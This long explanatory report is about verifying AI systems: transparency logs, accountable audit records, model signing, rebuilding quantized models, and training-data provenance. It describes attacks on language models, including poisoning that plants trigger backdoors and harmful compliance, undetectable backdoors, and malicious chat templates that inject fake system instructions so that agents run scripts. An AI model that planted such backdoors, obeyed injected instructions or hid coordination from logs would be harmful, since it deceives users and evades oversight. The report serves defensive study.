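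In September 2025 the logs exposed certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses. The security blog Unmitigated Risk points out that an improper certificate had stayed valid for months, and that nobody can tell afterwards how it was used. The entries were public throughout, but a log helps only if somebody checks it for the right thing.

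Discovering such failures used to depend more on luck. SSLMate's history of them describes an administrator of a university's medical site who accidentally received a certificate for the whole university. WoSign, the authority that issued it, did not report the incident to browser makers, and the public learned of it a year later.

Certificate Transparency is much weaker against dishonest log operators. As Educated Guesswork explains, a browser checks only that the operator has promised to log a certificate, so an operator could make the promise and never add the entry. Chrome therefore requires promises from two logs, or three for certificates valid for more than 180 days. To keep a certificate secret, a dishonest certificate authority would need at least two dishonestly run logs. However, the authority chooses the logs, which Kong and colleagues say limits the benefit.

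Browsers could ask a log for proof that it includes a certificate, but the request would tell the log operator which site the user was visiting. Chrome instead takes a small sample of logs' promises to include certificates and checks whether Google knows about them, through a lookup that partly hides which promise is being checked, so the check relies on Google. According to agwa.name (2025), Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing Certificate Transparency once they are 70 days out of date, so old browsers lose even the basic protection.

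Kong and colleagues report that Certificate Transparency has no deployed mechanism to check for split views, in which a log operator shows different people different logs. Monitors can compare roots with each other. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025. In six cases a log never added an entry that its operator had promised to add, and in four it signed inconsistent roots. The inconsistent roots came from ordinary mistakes. One operator reused a key for a test log, another botched a recovery, and a third connected a test system to live data, which ruined two logs. A log can't recover from signing an inconsistent root, so its operator has to retire it.

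These operators weren't trying to hide anything, but an attacker would show the false root only to the victim, so monitors would be unlikely to see it.

Stronger defences exist mostly as prototypes and trials. In CTng, monitors exchange what they have seen and jointly sign the result, and a browser needs to contact only one of them for updates. The design assumes that there are at least 2f + 1 monitors, where f is the known maximum number that are dishonest. The prototype supported 32 monitors with up to eight dishonest, and handled more certificates than are currently issued worldwide.

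*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) proposes certificates with public logging built in, so that each certificate contains an inclusion proof showing that it has been logged, instead of a promise to log it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google was testing these certificates with Cloudflare in March and planned to expand their use in phases until the third quarter of 2027.

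Public witness networks are also at an early stage. Google's team offers development witnesses that, according to transparency.dev, "should not be relied upon for any reason". IPng runs testing and staging witnesses but lists its production witness as under construction. An agency that wanted witnesses for its decision log today would probably have to recruit some itself.

### Proving guilt and innocence

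Detecting a split view is more useful if the evidence convinces outsiders. Computer scientists call a system strongly accountable if each participant can check the others' behaviour and prove any misbehaviour to a third party. The evidence must also protect honest participants from false accusations.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built PeerReview, a general system of this kind for networks of computers with different owners. In one of their examples, a server with ten units of storage to lend grants eight to one client and five to another. Each client sees a permissible answer, and the server can keep a separate log for each client in which the total never exceeds ten.

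In PeerReview, a sender signs the latest value of its log's hash chain and attaches the signature to every message. The recipient returns a similar signature with its acknowledgement and forwards the sender's signature to the sender's witnesses. Each witness demands every log entry between the earliest and latest signatures it holds. If a server keeps different logs for two clients, it can produce a chain that matches one client's signatures or the other's, but not both. Witnesses also replay the log through a correct copy of the software. If the replay gives different outputs from those in the log, the log and its signatures prove that the server broke the rules.

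The system gives two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest one, every honest computer eventually has proof against a guilty party or suspects it permanently.
- **Accuracy:** nobody can produce valid proof against an honest computer, and any suspicion of it ends once it answers.

The party that PeerReview identifies may be an accomplice that passed on a bad message rather than the party that started the trouble, so PeerReview falls short of Künnemann and colleagues' standard of identifying every guilty party. Its accuracy property would protect an honest host in a dispute with the agency, because the agency's signed acknowledgement would show which score the agency received.

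PeerReview needs only one honest witness for each computer, because that witness can pass its evidence to everyone else. If a tenth of the computers are dishonest and each computer has five randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that all five are dishonest is about 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. In a network of 100 computers, the chance that at least one computer has only dishonest witnesses is about 0.1%. These figures don't apply if an agency can pick its own witnesses.

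Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that PeerReview, too, has difficulty with false inputs. Replay also requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and many AI systems don't.

### Audita and the framing of innocent agents

The false-accusation problem is harder when AI agents give each other instructions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses this with a record in which each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it intends. A recorder groups the messages by period and seals each group with a signed Merkle root. After an accident, Audita discards messages with invalid signatures or broken links, then reruns the events with particular messages changed to identify which ones affected the outcome.

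It grades each agent's involvement from 0 to 1. If two commands would each have caused the accident alone, both would have to change to prevent it, so the agents responsible each get 1/2.

An insider can still frame an innocent agent without forging anything. Suppose a malicious agent issues a harmful command only when a colleague's ordinary message is present. The message is then a cause of the harm, because the harm wouldn't have happened without it. Audita therefore separates causation from guilt, and finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own signed conduct broke a duty registered beforehand. Du and Chen prove that an agent that kept to its duties can't be found culpable, even if other agents with valid keys conspire against it. This extends PeerReview's accuracy guarantee to innocent parties who contributed to the harm.

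Audita was tested in 600 simulated incidents. The attackers made the victim fully involved every time, but Audita never found the victim culpable and always identified the attacker. In 450 tests with forged records, the forgery framed an innocent party every time when the log was unsigned, but it never changed the verdict from the signed record. Deleting messages made Audita's verdict less precise, but the range it reported always contained the true answer, and it flagged who had written the missing messages. In 300 trials of accidents with no culprit, Audita blamed nobody. Language models that read the same logs named someone every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

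The guarantees apply only if nobody steals a key and Audita can rerun the system exactly. On 184 existing logs that it couldn't rerun, Audita named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language models, which were right 41% to 51% of the time. The tests didn't include physical robots or systems in commercial use.

The choice of duties matters even more. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the facts, findings of guilt changed in 69.8% of cases. If the benefits agency wrote the duties for its own staff and suppliers, it could clear itself in advance with a lax rule. Audita will also clear an agent that follows every duty but still produces a wrong answer.

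### Decisions that nobody logs

A host doesn't need to keep two logs if it never records the decision. It could also run the model three times with slightly different incomes and log only the lowest score. An append-only log shows that nobody removed an entry, but it doesn't show that the host recorded every event. Witnesses can't help, because they all see the same incomplete log.

Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025), in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, analyse this problem for companies that share personal data. Their protocol, OTrace, requires companies to report each use of the data to an agent acting for the consumer. They define completeness as having no reports missing, and distinguish four grounds for expecting it. The benefits case has rough equivalents:

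| Why someone might expect a complete record | Example in the benefits case |
|---|---|
| The record keeper is trustworthy | A tax office that reliably logs every request for earnings |
| The affected person can check | The applicant confirms what she agreed to share |
| Two parties record the same event, and at least one is trustworthy | The tax office and the agency both log the transfer of her earnings |
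| The law punishes missing records | A member of staff at the agency overrides the score |

When two organisations record the same event, their logs can be checked against each other, as in double-entry bookkeeping. If the tax office logs a transfer and the agency doesn't, a comparison will show the gap. But when an agency employee overrides a score, no other organisation has a record of it. Liao and colleagues find that records of such local processing depend on legal penalties even when the company supplying the data is honest. If the supplier and the recipient might both be dishonest, they could agree to omit a transfer, so the records of sharing and access also depend on legal penalties.

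Activity outside the log also limits Audita. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels, an average of 15.7% of the responsibility was hidden. Audita missed some guilty agents as a result, but it didn't implicate any innocent ones.

Certificate Transparency reduces omissions because browsers reject unlogged certificates. A benefits refusal takes effect when the agency doesn't pay, and the applicant can't reject it the way a browser rejects a certificate. A rule that unlogged refusals are invalid could give the agency a similar incentive to log them, provided the applicant has a receipt to show that she applied.

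Hardware can narrow the gap further. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending every action through a gateway whose chip attests that the gateway is running unmodified recording software. They haven't built this, and it wouldn't catch an agency official who bypasses the gateway and types a refusal by hand.

### Public blockchains or witnessed logs

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Agent Flight Recorder for disputes in which the organisation running the log is a party. In one scenario, a company's AI agent delegates a task to another company's agent, and the task causes harm. The companies disagree about who authorised the task, and neither will accept the other's log.

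The recorder stores what the agent proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran, what changed, and who delegated the task. It puts the events into a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them. It then hashes the tree's root with the previously published value and posts the result on a public blockchain. If the operator posts two values for the same period, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. With public posting, the system detected all ten test forks that hash chains and Merkle trees had missed.

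Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Using measured usage and assumed fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated that publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a rollup (a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum) or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter events before the next value was published.

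The blockchain's main advantage is that the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. This helps two companies whose agents meet for the first time. It matters less for a benefits agency, because a legislature or tribunal can name witnesses before any dispute arises. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one, although they didn't test either against their system.

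A blockchain also leaves a dishonest operator ways to cheat. Someone checking the record has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and the operator could direct the applicant to one account and the auditor to another. The operator can also delay publication, or withhold the record, since the blockchain holds only the hashes. Most applicants would read the blockchain through somebody else's website, whereas their own software could check witnesses' signatures directly.

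For the agency, independently appointed witnesses with a high signature threshold are the better main defence. Adding a blockchain would be cheap and would make collusion harder, because colluding witnesses would also have to keep both the applicant and the auditor from checking the same public account. Publishing one root a day would cost less than a dollar a year on the rollup, or about $2,500 a year on Ethereum itself, at the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume.

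## How can users check that a model is the one its developer released?

Suppose the vendor in the benefits case publishes its model on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. A volunteer downloads the weights, makes a quantized copy that needs much less memory, and uploads it under another account. The cloud host downloads that copy and uses it to score applications. The vendor, Hugging Face, the volunteer and the host have all had a chance to change the model, but the agency agreed only to the vendor's version.

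A signature made at one step in distribution doesn't protect the next step. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Linux Mint, an operating system whose packages were all signed. Attackers broke into a web server and sent visitors to a doctored copy of the whole system. The hashes on the project's site didn't match the doctored copy, but nothing made users compare them, and within a couple of hours the attackers controlled about a hundred machines.

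### Connecting the steps

Torres-Arias and colleagues built a remedy, in-toto, that uses two kinds of signed record. The project's owner signs a *layout*, which lists the steps, the public keys of the people or machines allowed to carry out each step, and the files each step may take in and produce. Whoever carries out a step signs a *link*, which records the command they ran and the hashes of the files before and after.

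The vendor's layout might have three steps: export the weights, test them and quantize them. Before installing the model, the host's software would:

1. check the vendor's signature on the layout and make sure the layout hasn't expired;
2. check that every step has a link signed with a key that the layout allows for that step;
3. check that the hashes join up, so that the file that went into quantization is the one that came out of the export;
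4. run any inspections the layout asks for, such as unpacking the delivered file and looking for contents that no step produced.

If someone swaps the weights between export and quantization, the two hashes won't match. If someone skips the tests, a link will be missing.

A dishonest participant, or someone who steals a participant's key, can fake only that participant's step. The layout can limit this damage by requiring several parties to repeat a step and report the same result. Someone who steals the owner's key can write a new layout and fake every step, so Torres-Arias and colleagues advise keeping that key offline.

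They also studied 30 attacks on software suppliers between January 2010 and January 2019, and asked whether three existing in-toto deployments would have detected them. All three would have detected the 23 attacks in which nobody had stolen a signing key. The other seven involved a stolen key, although the researchers had to assume this in one case. The deployment that never required several parties to agree on a step would have detected two of the seven, Debian's would have detected four, and the monitoring company Datadog's would have detected all seven. The overall detection rates were therefore 83%, 90% and 100%.

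Those rates are probably optimistic. The designers of in-toto worked them out after the attacks, sometimes by guessing what access the attackers had, and none of the attackers had been trying to get around in-toto. The overhead looks manageable, though. At Datadog, the records took up about 19% of the software repository, and checking them added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation.

For shared models, the bigger obstacle is that the owner has to know who the participants are before it can list their keys, and some may be volunteers it has never heard of.

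### Signing the model's files

Model publishers have mostly adopted a simpler method. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the latest weights with an outdated configuration file without invalidating any signature.

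The publisher can sign with an ordinary long-lived key, but a thief who copies such a key can go on signing models until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by giving each signature its own short-lived certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the process:

1. The vendor's engineer or training program proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons.
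2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. It lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest with the matching secret key.
4. Sigstore's public transparency log records the signature and certificate, and the vendor uploads a proof of inclusion along with the model.

The log lets users check the signature years later, because it is evidence that the vendor signed while the certificate was still valid. An employee who signs an unauthorised model in the company's name also leaves a public entry in the log, but someone at the company has to be watching for it, as the Fina certificates showed.

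To check a model, a user tells the verification program which identity to expect and which login provider should have confirmed it. The program checks the certificate, the signature and the log entry, then hashes the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to expect the address granite.preview@ibm.com for Granite models. Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own email address, so a valid signature from an unknown address doesn't show that the developer signed the model.

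An insider could alter a model after training but before anyone signs it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, therefore recommends signing the files as soon as they exist and again at publication. It also recommends that users check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it into memory, since someone could change the file on disk in between.

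### Three levels, and who has reached them

CoSAI divides model signing into three levels of maturity. Applied to the benefits case, they look like this:

| Level | What the publisher signs | What the agency could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The model's files | The files are the ones the vendor signed |
| 2. Chained signatures | Links from a model to the models and other parts it depends on | The quantized copy names the vendor's model as its source |
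| 3. Structured attestations | Detailed statements about how the model was made, how it performs and which rules it meets | The vendor states that the model passed a particular test, and the agency's software rejects models without such a statement |

A signed claim can be false at any level. CoSAI responds that users who catch a publisher lying can stop trusting it. This is a stronger check on a company with a reputation to lose than on an anonymous account.

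Several large publishers have reached the first level. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face, and IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models* reports signatures for every released version of Granite 4.0. OpenSSF reports that in an experiment with Kaggle, another site for sharing models, signatures tied each model to its author's identity, so users could distinguish a Meta model from one uploaded by an impostor.

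None of these publishers reports how many users check the signatures. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that people may set up hard-to-use tools wrongly or skip the check.

### How signing would fare against real attacks

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan, published by the security project Malspark, found five malicious models from two attackers. People had downloaded them 2,428 times, although one person may account for several downloads. There may be more malicious models, because a scan finds only the tricks it looks for.

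All five models were GGUF files, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that turns each conversation into the model's input text. The template can add instructions that the user never sees.

One attacker, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows trojan appended after the weights. Programs that load GGUF files never read that far, so the models worked normally. Days later, Mir2k rewrote both chat templates to make the models start every answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The other attacker's templates inserted a fake system instruction when a trigger phrase appeared, to make AI agents download and run a script.

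A signature wouldn't have stopped Mir2k, who could have signed both versions. Pinning would have helped, because a user who pins a version records its hash and refuses any file with a different one. Anyone who had pinned Mir2k's first upload would have kept the original template. The trojan would still have been on their disk, but the model wouldn't have printed the command to start it.

Pinning doesn't help if the first version is already harmful. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes a campaign that the company Pluto Security discovered. From September 2026, an attacker used seven accounts to upload 31 malicious repositories that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known model. The most popular, "qwen2-tiny", had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained a script that mined cryptocurrency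 on the victim's computer, and no model. The script ran if the user had allowed the download to execute its own code. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it. After Hugging Face and a Chinese platform removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

A signature could have exposed these impostors only if users had known whose signature to expect. The attacker could have signed "qwen2-tiny" with a valid certificate for an official-looking email address. A missing signature would not have been suspicious either if many honest publishers also left their models unsigned.

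| Attack | Does a signature check catch it? | Does a pinned hash catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else changes a signed model on the way to the user | Yes | Yes, if the user recorded the hash of the genuine file |
| A publisher adds something harmful in a later update | No, because the publisher signs the update too | Yes |
| A publisher is malicious from the start | No | No |
| An impostor uses a similar name | Only if the user demands the real publisher's identity | No, if the user pinned the impostor's file |

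Someone has to inspect the file's contents to catch a publisher who was malicious from the start. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, searches for hidden data and suspicious templates without running the model, and can build a clean file with the same weights. But the clean file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature no longer matches it.

### Why the vendor's signature doesn't cover the copy

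When a volunteer quantizes a model, the new file has a new hash, so the vendor's signature can't match it. The volunteer can sign the new file, and CoSAI recommends a new signature whenever someone quantizes a model. But Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the new signature shows only where the copy came from. A volunteer who had added a backdoor could also sign the result.

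To connect the copy to the vendor's weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same result, a process called re-derivation. This requires everything that went into the original conversion:

- **the full-precision weights**;
- **the recipe**, which sets the number format for each tensor (one of the several hundred arrays of weights in the models that Liu and Tsai tested);
- **the calibration file**, if the volunteer used one, which estimates how much each weight matters and comes from running the model on sample text;
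- **the parts other than weights**, such as the tokenizer and chat template;
- **the environment**, meaning the version of the conversion program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file from each repository, they checked whether an outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration file, and whether the publisher had recorded the program version and the build environment. None of the 198 files met all of these conditions.

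The count of zero reflects what publishers recorded about their files, and the GGUF file format made it almost inevitable. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a file could pass only if its publisher described that environment elsewhere. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, where publishers describe their models. Nineteen cards named the version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, but none named the compiler or the type of processor used to build it.

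For 148 of the 198 files, the full-precision weights and any calibration file were publicly available, and only the record of the program version and environment was missing. This count is lenient because a fine-tuned model qualified if its parent model's weights were available. The number fell to 111 if the repository itself had to supply a full-precision file.

### Rebuilding the files anyway

A file can be reproduced even if its record is incomplete. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by a publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one. After they supplied the recipe and the right compiler setting, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers.

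They could read the quantization recipe from the published file. The model card gave only a general label, "Q4_K_M", and the publisher had departed from that label's standard recipe for some tensors. For the same publisher's quantized version of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, using the label's standard recipe reproduced 263 of 363 tensors, and using the full recipe reproduced all of them.

The compiler setting controls when the processor rounds. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 and then an answer of 0.01. If it combines the multiplication and subtraction into one operation, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0088. Only some compilers combine the two by default.

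Differences this small matter because of how quantization works. The program divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, which it later multiplies by a scale for the block. It tries to choose the scale that minimises the error. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one it chooses, and therefore the stored numbers.

In one test, an Apple computer and a Linux computer with default settings produced different files in three of the four formats tried. When Liu and Tsai turned off the combined operation, the files matched in all four formats. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

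The one file of the eight that they couldn't reproduce came from an older version of llama.cpp, which tailors its code to the machine that compiles it. The best of the six configurations they tried matched only 170 of the file's 339 tensors. On arm64, the type of processor in recent Apple computers, they reproduced five of the eight files. Two of the three failures were harmless, because the files differed only in how the processors had stored blocks of zeros.

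Three of the rebuilt files were also among the 198 in the survey, so someone willing to read the recipe from the file and guess the environment can check at least those three. Nobody has measured how many of the others could be checked this way.

Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the calibration file from the same model and sample text, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to supply the calibration file they used.

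### Why close isn't good enough

A checker that accepts nearly identical copies to avoid these problems lets an attacker hide changes among the differences that untampered rebuilds produce. Liu and Tsai found that about two million small edits, scattered at random through a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could pass as normal variation.

A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. In one experiment, changing the stored values for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every edit was too small for the experiment's statistical checks to flag. But the same method failed to change the model's answer to "two plus two equals".

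Like spot checks on the agency's decisions, rebuilding a random sample of the file can miss rare changes. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker changed 100 of those blocks, a checker would need to rebuild about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one that was changed. An exact rebuild of the whole file reveals even a single changed weight.

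### What an exact rebuild misses

Re-derivation tests whether the volunteer converted the vendor's weights honestly. It can't detect poisoned training data or weights that were malicious before conversion. Attackers can even prepare weights that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites a success rate of 88.7% for one attack of this kind. Liu and Tsai ran published code for such an attack on a small model and didn't get it to work, but they didn't investigate further.

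A dishonest volunteer could also choose a calibration file to steer the result. Anyone who repeats the conversion with that file will get the same copy. The record shows which file the volunteer used, but someone would have to examine the file to judge whether it was a reasonable choice.

Liu and Tsai also left the chat template unchecked, because they compared only the tensors and took the template and other metadata from the published file. A comparison like theirs would have missed both of Mir2k's tricks, since the trojan sat after the last tensor and the harmful instructions were in the template. To catch them, a checker has to compare the template with the original developer's and make sure the file contains nothing extra.

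### What Debian does differently

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has spent years making its software easy to rebuild. Its tests build each package twice under deliberately different conditions, and Liu and Tsai report that the two builds are identical for over 96% of the packages in one release. That figure isn't directly comparable to the zero for quantized models, which is the number of files with a complete record, not the number that rebuild identically.

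Debian's methods are the more useful part of the comparison. Many differences between two builds of a Debian package come from details such as timestamps and folder names, which the developers can standardise or remove. Debian records the rest of the build environment in a file that accompanies the package. With quantized models, the differences are in the weights themselves, so removing superficial details won't help. People who convert models have to choose settings that give the same result everywhere or record the settings they used.

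Several independent organisations rebuild Debian's packages and publish signed in-toto links with the results, so users don't have to rebuild anything. A user's installer can require a minimum number of these organisations to agree, so an attacker would have to compromise that many rebuilders as well as Debian's own build system.

Liu and Tsai propose a similar arrangement for models. Rebuilders would publish signed results in a transparency log, where nobody could remove a report of a mismatch without anyone noticing. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false copy, if honest conversions always produce the same file. The agency could then look up the volunteer's copy in the log instead of converting the model.

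### What a sufficient record would contain

For this to work, whoever converts the model has to sign a record containing:

- the hash of the full-precision weights they started from;
- the number format of every tensor;
- the hash of the exact calibration file;
- the version of the conversion program, the relevant compiler settings and the type of processor;
- the hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata;
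- the hash of the finished file.

The full-precision weights and the calibration file also have to be available, since nobody can rebuild a model from hashes. If the volunteer made the full-precision GGUF file from the vendor's original, someone has to check that conversion too. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for one model and got an identical file.

Existing standards require less. A bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. CycloneDX, one of the main standards for these lists, has a version for machine learning that covers models and datasets. Sharif objects that such lists describe where a model came from but provide no cryptographic way to check it. A publisher could fix part of this by signing the list, but a signature wouldn't add missing information, and Liu and Tsai found that CycloneDX doesn't require the calibration file or the build environment.

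Sharif proposes a more ambitious scheme in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's standards body. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one. The scheme would link signed records for the training data, the weights, the quantized copy, the deployed system and each individual output. The record for a quantized copy includes the hashes of the original and the copy, the name and hash of the conversion program, and the size of the error in each layer.

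A volunteer could fill in every field and still leave the agency unable to rebuild the copy. The draft has no field for the calibration file. The hash of the conversion program identifies the program, but someone with a different computer couldn't use it to build an equivalent. Liu and Tsai, who examined the August 2026 version, add that a targeted edit could stay within the error limits for each layer. In the March version, the signature on the original model covers only its weights, so it would remain valid if someone rewrote the chat template. The OpenSSF standard is stronger here, because its manifest can cover all the model's files.

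Even without better standards, the agency could require the vendor to quantize the model and sign the result, which would remove the volunteer from the chain. The agency would still be trusting the vendor, but it already does that when it accepts the original weights. If it can't get a signed quantized copy, it could quantize the signed original weights itself and record the hash of the file it approves.

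## Can a model be traced to the data and training that produced it?

A signature or an exact rebuild can connect the host's copy of a model to the vendor's original weights, but neither shows where those weights came from. The benefits agency might also want to know which past applications the vendor trained on, whether anyone relabelled them, and whether the vendor trained the model as it claims.

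Even the first of these can be hard to establish, because a training dataset isn't always a fixed set of files. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, copyright and privacy keep publishers from distributing the images, so users download them from the original websites, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list.

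### Replacing the images behind a list

If a website's owner stops paying for its name, someone else can buy the name and decide what its addresses return. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. An attacker could use them for poisoning, which means planting or altering training data to change how a model behaves.

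To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domain names for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each one with a "not found" error. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, which made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this attack and found none.

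Publishers can guard against this by listing a hash of each image, so that the user's software can discard any download that doesn't match. Only two of the ten datasets had hashes at the time, and most download programs for those two ignored them. The publishers of six others added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes, because a website that resizes or recompresses an image changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have discarded 1.8 million images, probably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which give similar-looking images similar values, would keep most of these, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with a matching hash.

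A hash can't help if the data was already bad when the publisher recorded it. Wikipedia releases complete snapshots of its English edition twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can vandalise an article shortly before it is copied. Editors may undo the damage within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the vandalised version, and any hash of the snapshot will match. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring defences such as limits on how fast one person can edit. They suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release.

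### How little poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents an attacker would need to plant in a model's training data. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

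The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of a 13-billion-parameter model's training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have had a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one.

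Souly and colleagues also tested a more worrying behaviour. They fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. More complicated behaviour, such as sabotage by an AI agent, might also take more than 250 documents to teach.

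### Why inspecting the finished model may not be enough

A model's training history matters more because inspecting the finished model can't always reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor that is infeasible to find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company later sells customers a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

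The paper gives two main ways to plant a backdoor. One works on any model and hides a digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce, in the last digits of the numbers in an application. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only send applications to the model can't find one that exposes the backdoor, but someone who can read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures.

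The other way hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program starts from. These look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and it covers only simple kinds of model, such as networks with one hidden layer of random features. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this would work with more popular training methods.

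An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the rule must be learnable from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But defenders usually start with no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof doesn't apply to attackers who can write to the weights or choose the random numbers.

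A backdoor planted by an outsider can therefore be recovered in principle, but one planted by a dishonest vendor may not be. This makes a training record most valuable when the vendor is the suspect. It also means the record has to include the random numbers used in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out.

### Recording hashes without checking the training

The simplest training record is a set of hashes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains a customer's model and signs the hashes of the dataset, the finished model and its test results. The platform handles tables and images. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a hash chain that runs from the model's starting weights to its final ones.

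An auditor can check such a record in seconds, but the check doesn't show that the record matches the actual training. A vendor that controlled the recording could train a model on a poisoned dataset and record the hash of a clean dataset next to the model's hash, and the chain would still pass. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its checks don't verify that the training was carried out correctly. To verify that, someone has to repeat some of the training, check a mathematical proof of it, or trust the hardware that ran it.

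### Repeating part of the training

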